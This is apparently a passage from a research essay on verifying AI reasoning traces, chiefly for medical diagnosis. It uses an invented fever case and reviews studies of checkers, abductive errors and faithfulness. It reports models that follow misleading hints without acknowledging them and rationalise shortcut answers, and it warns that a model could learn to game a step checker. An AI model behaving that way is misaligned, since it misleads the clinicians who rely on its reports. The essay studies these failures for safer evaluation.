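Parts of this design already exist. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rewrite a trace so that every step is a computation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion. A program redoes the computations, and a language model judges the rest. If a step fails, the system returns an error report and the original model tries again, up to five times. With one Qwen3 model in every role, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.0% on 30 competition mathematics problems, from 60.3% to 89.3%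 on planning a robot's route, and from 36.0% to 70.0% on puzzles about family relationships. On the family puzzles, a simpler method in which the model drafts questions to check its own answer reached 70.3%. Those puzzles contain little that a program can calculate, so *VeryTrace*'s advantage over simpler methods probably comes mostly from the exact tests.

VeryTrace has no type for abduction, so a diagnosis would have to count as a deduction. A diagnosis doesn't logically follow from the findings, but the language model would be judging whether it does.

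Medical checkers have tended to apply one broad test to every kind of step. With a prompt from *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, a model labels every step correct or incorrect by the same criteria. The label alone does not show what is wrong with a rejected step. *VeriDx* (2026) comes closer to matching the test to the step, with separate checks on the patient's findings, the rival diagnoses and whether the model is settling on a diagnosis too early.

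*SAFE* (2026), a system for questions that require several documents, forbids the model to write sentences that mix a finding with an inference, so the system does not have to split them.

### Six steps about one patient

Suppose a model writes the following about the woman with the fever before anyone has scanned her. The hospital's policy and all the numbers are invented.

1. The record gives a temperature of 38.9°C, flank pain and painful urination.
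2. A kidney infection is the most likely cause, because a stone seldom causes fever and a bladder infection seldom causes flank pain.
3. Laboratories find bacteria in the urine of 90% of patients with a kidney infection, so if she has one, there is a 90% chance of finding bacteria in hers.
4. The laboratory found none, so a kidney infection is slightly less likely than before but still the leading diagnosis.
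5. Hospital policy is to give a certain antibiotic for a suspected kidney infection, so she should have it.
6. The dose is 5 mg per kilogram and she weighs 64 kg, so she needs 340 mg.

The checker looks for the finding in the patient's record. It has to check for negation and dates as well as matching words, because "no flank pain" also contains "flank pain", and the temperature might be last week's. Here the record agrees with the step, so the step passes.

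The diagnosis has to be more likely than every alternative, including any that the model failed to name. In the earlier calculation, a kidney infection had a probability of 86% against the two named alternatives and 60% with appendicitis included. It is the most likely diagnosis either way, so the step passes, but the checker should add appendicitis to the list. Whether 60% is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

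The strict test suits the prediction, which follows if the 90% figure is right and nothing sets her apart from the patients it is based on, such as antibiotics she took last week. Her record mentions none, so the step passes.

The checker has to judge which way the test result should change belief, and by how much. Suppose laboratories find no bacteria in 90% of patients with a stone or appendicitis, and in 10% of those with a kidney or bladder infection.

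| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of finding no bacteria | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney infection | 60.0% | 0.1 | 15.3% |
| Kidney stone | 6.7% | 0.9 | 15.3% |
| Bladder infection | 3.3% | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Appendicitis | 30.0% | 0.9 | 68.6% |

The model correctly lowered its probability estimate for a kidney infection, but by far too little. The infection is no longer the leading diagnosis, so the step fails. On a script concordance question, the model would have answered −1, while the calculation supports −2.

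The checker needs to know whether the treatment rule covers this patient and whether an exception applies to her. If the policy excludes anyone allergic to the drug and her record lists that allergy, the step fails. The rule also depends on her having a kidney infection, which is now fairly unlikely.

The dose calculation fails because five times 64 is 320, not 340. A language model need not do this arithmetic. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which describes a step checker for mathematics, leaves calculation errors out of the checker's instructions because ordinary code can often handle them.

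A checker that used a single standard for all six steps would do worse:

| Step | Right verdict | Purely deductive check | Purely plausibility-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2. Diagnosis | Accept | **Reject** | Accept |
| 3. Prediction | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 4. Test result | Reject | Reject | **Accept** |
| 5. Treatment rule | Reject | **Accept** | **Accept** |
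| 6. Dose | Reject | Reject | **Accept** |

The deductive check rejects the diagnosis because the findings do not entail it. It correctly rejects the conclusion drawn from the test result, but only by accident, since it would also have rejected the correct conclusion, "a kidney infection is now unlikely". It accepts the treatment because the argument for it, which omits the allergy, is valid as written.

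A reader who judges steps only by whether they sound reasonable would probably accept all six. A dose of 340 mg looks as plausible as 320 mg, and "slightly less likely" sounds suitably cautious. That reader would also have accepted an invented temperature. A strong model asked to judge plausibility might well notice the allergy or redo the multiplication, but it would then be applying the specific tests, with no guarantee that it would do so every time.

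### Deductive and abductive claims in RECV

There is some evidence from fact-checking that models handle the two kinds of inference very differently. Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, built RECV, a set of 1,500 real claims, each paired with evidence that supports or refutes it. Annotators marked whether each claim required deduction or abduction. Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then judged the claims under several kinds of prompt. These are the average error rates:

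| Source of the claims | Deductive claims | Errors | Abductive claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia) | 471 | 10.3% | 29 | 32.0% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (online claims about climate) | 398 | 15.6% | 102 | 48.6% |
| PHEMEPlus (social media rumours) | 464 | 20.1% | 36 | 44.7% |

The models' error rates were two to three times as high on abductive claims as on deductive ones. A single overall score would hide this difference. On VitaminC, for example, the combined error rate is only about 12% because so few of the claims are abductive.

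It is less clear that the models were bad at abduction itself. In CLIMATE-FEVER, the evidence supported 88 of the 102 abductive claims, so a program that always answered "supports" would have been wrong only 14% of the time. The models did much worse, and Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues observe that they avoid definite answers when evidence is incomplete. One claim is that recent climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, and the evidence describes the seasons on Neptune. The official answer is that the evidence supports the claim, because Pluto is near Neptune and probably similar. That inference is weak, and a model that required a stronger one had no middle answer to choose. Some of the errors may therefore come from models applying a stricter standard than the annotators did.

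Asking for an explanation often increased errors. With one simple prompt, GPT-4's error rate on the abductive climate claims rose from 20.6% to 47.1% when it had to explain its reasoning first. Claims in the explanations tended to be worded as certain when the evidence only suggested them. A checker could look for this by comparing how strongly each step is worded with how strong its evidence is.

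The abductive results come from only 167 claims and from models released in 2024 or earlier. RECV also measures how well models judge whole claims. It does not test whether a checker improves when it sorts steps before testing them.

### How the design fails

The checker may put a step in the wrong class. Even people find it hard to classify steps. RECV's annotators had an agreement score of 0.56 on the climate claims, which corresponds to agreeing on 78% of claims if they had two labels to choose from. Since about 80% of those claims were deductive, people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 68%. In one of the examples of deduction that Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues give, the evidence is that schools went into lockdown and a town asked residents to stay indoors, and the conclusion is that the town was "like warzone". That looks more like a judgement than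 a deduction.

A checker that treats the kidney infection diagnosis as a deduction raises a false alarm, and one that treats the dose calculation as a matter of judgement may miss the error. A model could cause the second mistake by writing "she probably needs about 340 mg", so the checker should classify steps by their content, not by words such as "probably". Exact tests are also quick enough to run on every number and quotation, whatever the type of step.

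The trace may never mention the right hypothesis, which is a more serious failure. If the checker had compared only the three diagnoses that the model named, a kidney infection and a stone would each have been at about 49% after the negative urine test, and the checker would have had no sign that appendicitis was more likely than either.

One precaution is to have another model list the possible diagnoses from the case alone, before it sees the trace. Zhong and colleagues' system similarly extracts the facts and constraints from a question before reading the answer, so that it is less likely to overlook a constraint that the answer breaks. Extracting them first, rather than while reading the answer, raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.0% in mathematics (one extra problem) and from 88.4% to 94.7% in planning, but lowered it slightly on the family puzzles. The precaution still fails if both models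 overlook the same disease.

The third danger is training a model to pass the check. The model could learn to name two weak rival explanations, dismiss each in a few words and add that further evidence might change the conclusion. Each sentence might pass even though the model had not weighed the explanations. The dose check is hard to cheat because 320 is the only right answer. The checks on the diagnosis and the test result are easier to cheat because they depend on judgement.

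Salimi and colleagues give a reason not to reward careful-sounding language. Across the eight models in AbductionBench, expressions of doubt and changes of direction in the middle of a trace were more common when the answer was wrong. In the three models they examined most closely, the hypotheses were also more varied in the traces that failed (a score of 0.70 against 0.59). Unresolved contradictions were a more useful warning, because they were more common in the failed traces from the first steps.

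They did not train any model against these measures, so their results do not show how quickly a model would learn to imitate good reasoning. A developer can make imitation harder by keeping some tests out of training, such as the one that changes a decisive finding in the case.

### Whether the model reasoned that way

Even if the model corrects its three mistakes and every step passes, the trace may still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. Two studies from 2026 tested for this in medicine by removing the facts a model cited and asking it the question again.

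*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models had to quote the part of the question that supported each step, and the researchers then blanked out one quoted part at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a similar method with 150 questions and six mostly smaller models. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. They interpret the difference as models reaching right answers by shortcuts and justifying them afterwards.

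These figures probably exaggerate the problem. When several findings support a diagnosis, removing one should often leave the diagnosis unchanged, even if the model used them all. That would also explain why right answers were more stable, since an easy question may contain several clues that each point to the answer. But a model that is unsure may change its answer after almost any edit. In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, the model changed its answer after "DiGeorge syndrome" was removed, although their summary of the case never mentions the syndrome. Some of the changes may therefore have been random.

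Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting agreement between models, because pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. But much of the difference in concepts may lie in how the models named them, since a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly.

Misleading hints provide stronger evidence. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but still followed wrong hints 80% of the time.

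A hint in a real clinic might be a referral letter that reads "probably a kidney infection". A model could adopt that diagnosis and then sensibly compare it with a kidney stone and a bladder infection. Checking the steps would not reveal the letter's influence, but running the case again without the letter might.

How often a model acknowledges using a hint can depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test with only one kind of hint would have been very misleading about how often the model acknowledges hints in general.

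*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make a trace unfaithful. An incomplete explanation can be accurate in what it includes, but when a hint decides the answer, a trace that omits it leaves out the fact the physician most needs.

Bowers and Ludäscher would avoid the problem by asking for evidence that people can check without trusting the model's account of itself. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to show that 474,397,531 is prime. It produced a certificate, a short list of numbers that anyone can use to confirm the claim by calculating remainders. The check works regardless of how the model found the numbers. They argue that the form of evidence should suit the field, with formal proofs in mathematics and arguments open to challenge in law and science.

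This works well for some steps in the trace about the woman with the fever, since anyone can look up her temperature or redo the multiplication. It works less well for the diagnosis, because a physician can check the reasons the model wrote down but can't easily tell whether it ignored others. Faithfulness also matters more when a hospital wants to predict how the model will behave with the next patient, because a model that follows referral letters will fail when a letter is wrong.

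### Checking the outcome or the case instead

Given these difficulties, a hospital might prefer to ignore the steps and count how often a model is right. Outcomes matter most to patients, and experts can often establish a diagnosis afterwards even if they disagree about the reasoning. Outcome checks also work whether or not the trace is faithful.

The usual objection to judging models by accuracy alone is that two models can be right equally often but reason very differently. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, compared small models on six sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. Two models each solved 63.6% of one set, yet the quality of their most confident reasoning traces differed by 16.5 points out of 100. Models with better traces on one set also tended to do better on others, which suggests that the scores measured more than style. However, a language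 model that had seen the correct answers graded the traces, and none of the questions resembled a patient's file. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, add that accuracy alone does little to help developers find out why a model failed.

A rubric for each case, in which physicians list in advance what a good answer must contain, is better than step checks, mainly because it catches omissions. If the rubric includes appendicitis, an answer that never mentions it loses marks.

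*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which physicians wrote 184 criteria for five difficult cases. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety. Weighting every criterion equally would have hidden the poor safety results. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend capping the score when a model makes a serious safety error, so that good marks elsewhere cannot make up for it. In the trace above, overlooking the allergy should be enough to reject the treatment plan, however sound the other steps are.

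Rubrics can also distinguish between kinds of step. Zhao and colleagues sorted their criteria for real laboratory reports by stage of reasoning. Ten models earned an average of 77% of the marks for identifying the relevant information, 39% for calculations, 37% for applying evidence to the patient and 16% for recommendations. They earned 17% for matching the case to published evidence, but that score is partly unfair because the criteria required a named source and the prompts did not ask for one. On simple questions about what guidelines recommend, the same models scored at least 97.5%.

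Experts have to work through a case before they can write a rubric for it. For a patient who has just arrived at a clinic, nobody has done this, and the eventual diagnosis is not yet known. Rubrics and outcomes are therefore better for choosing a model, while step checks can help with the current patient. Hospitals can also use past cases to test a step checker, by seeing whether it rejects the traces that led to wrong diagnoses or missed essential points. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) made a start on this by showing clinicians 50 diagnostic traces, some with right answers and some with wrong ones, along with a confidence score for every step.

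Outcome checks are harder to use in law, because a court's decision is not an independent record of what happened. A model may correctly predict a decision that was wrong, and some cases, like Laufer's, end without a ruling on the question. Lawyers can still write a rubric for a case, listing the precedents and objections a good argument must address, but they would often disagree about what to include.
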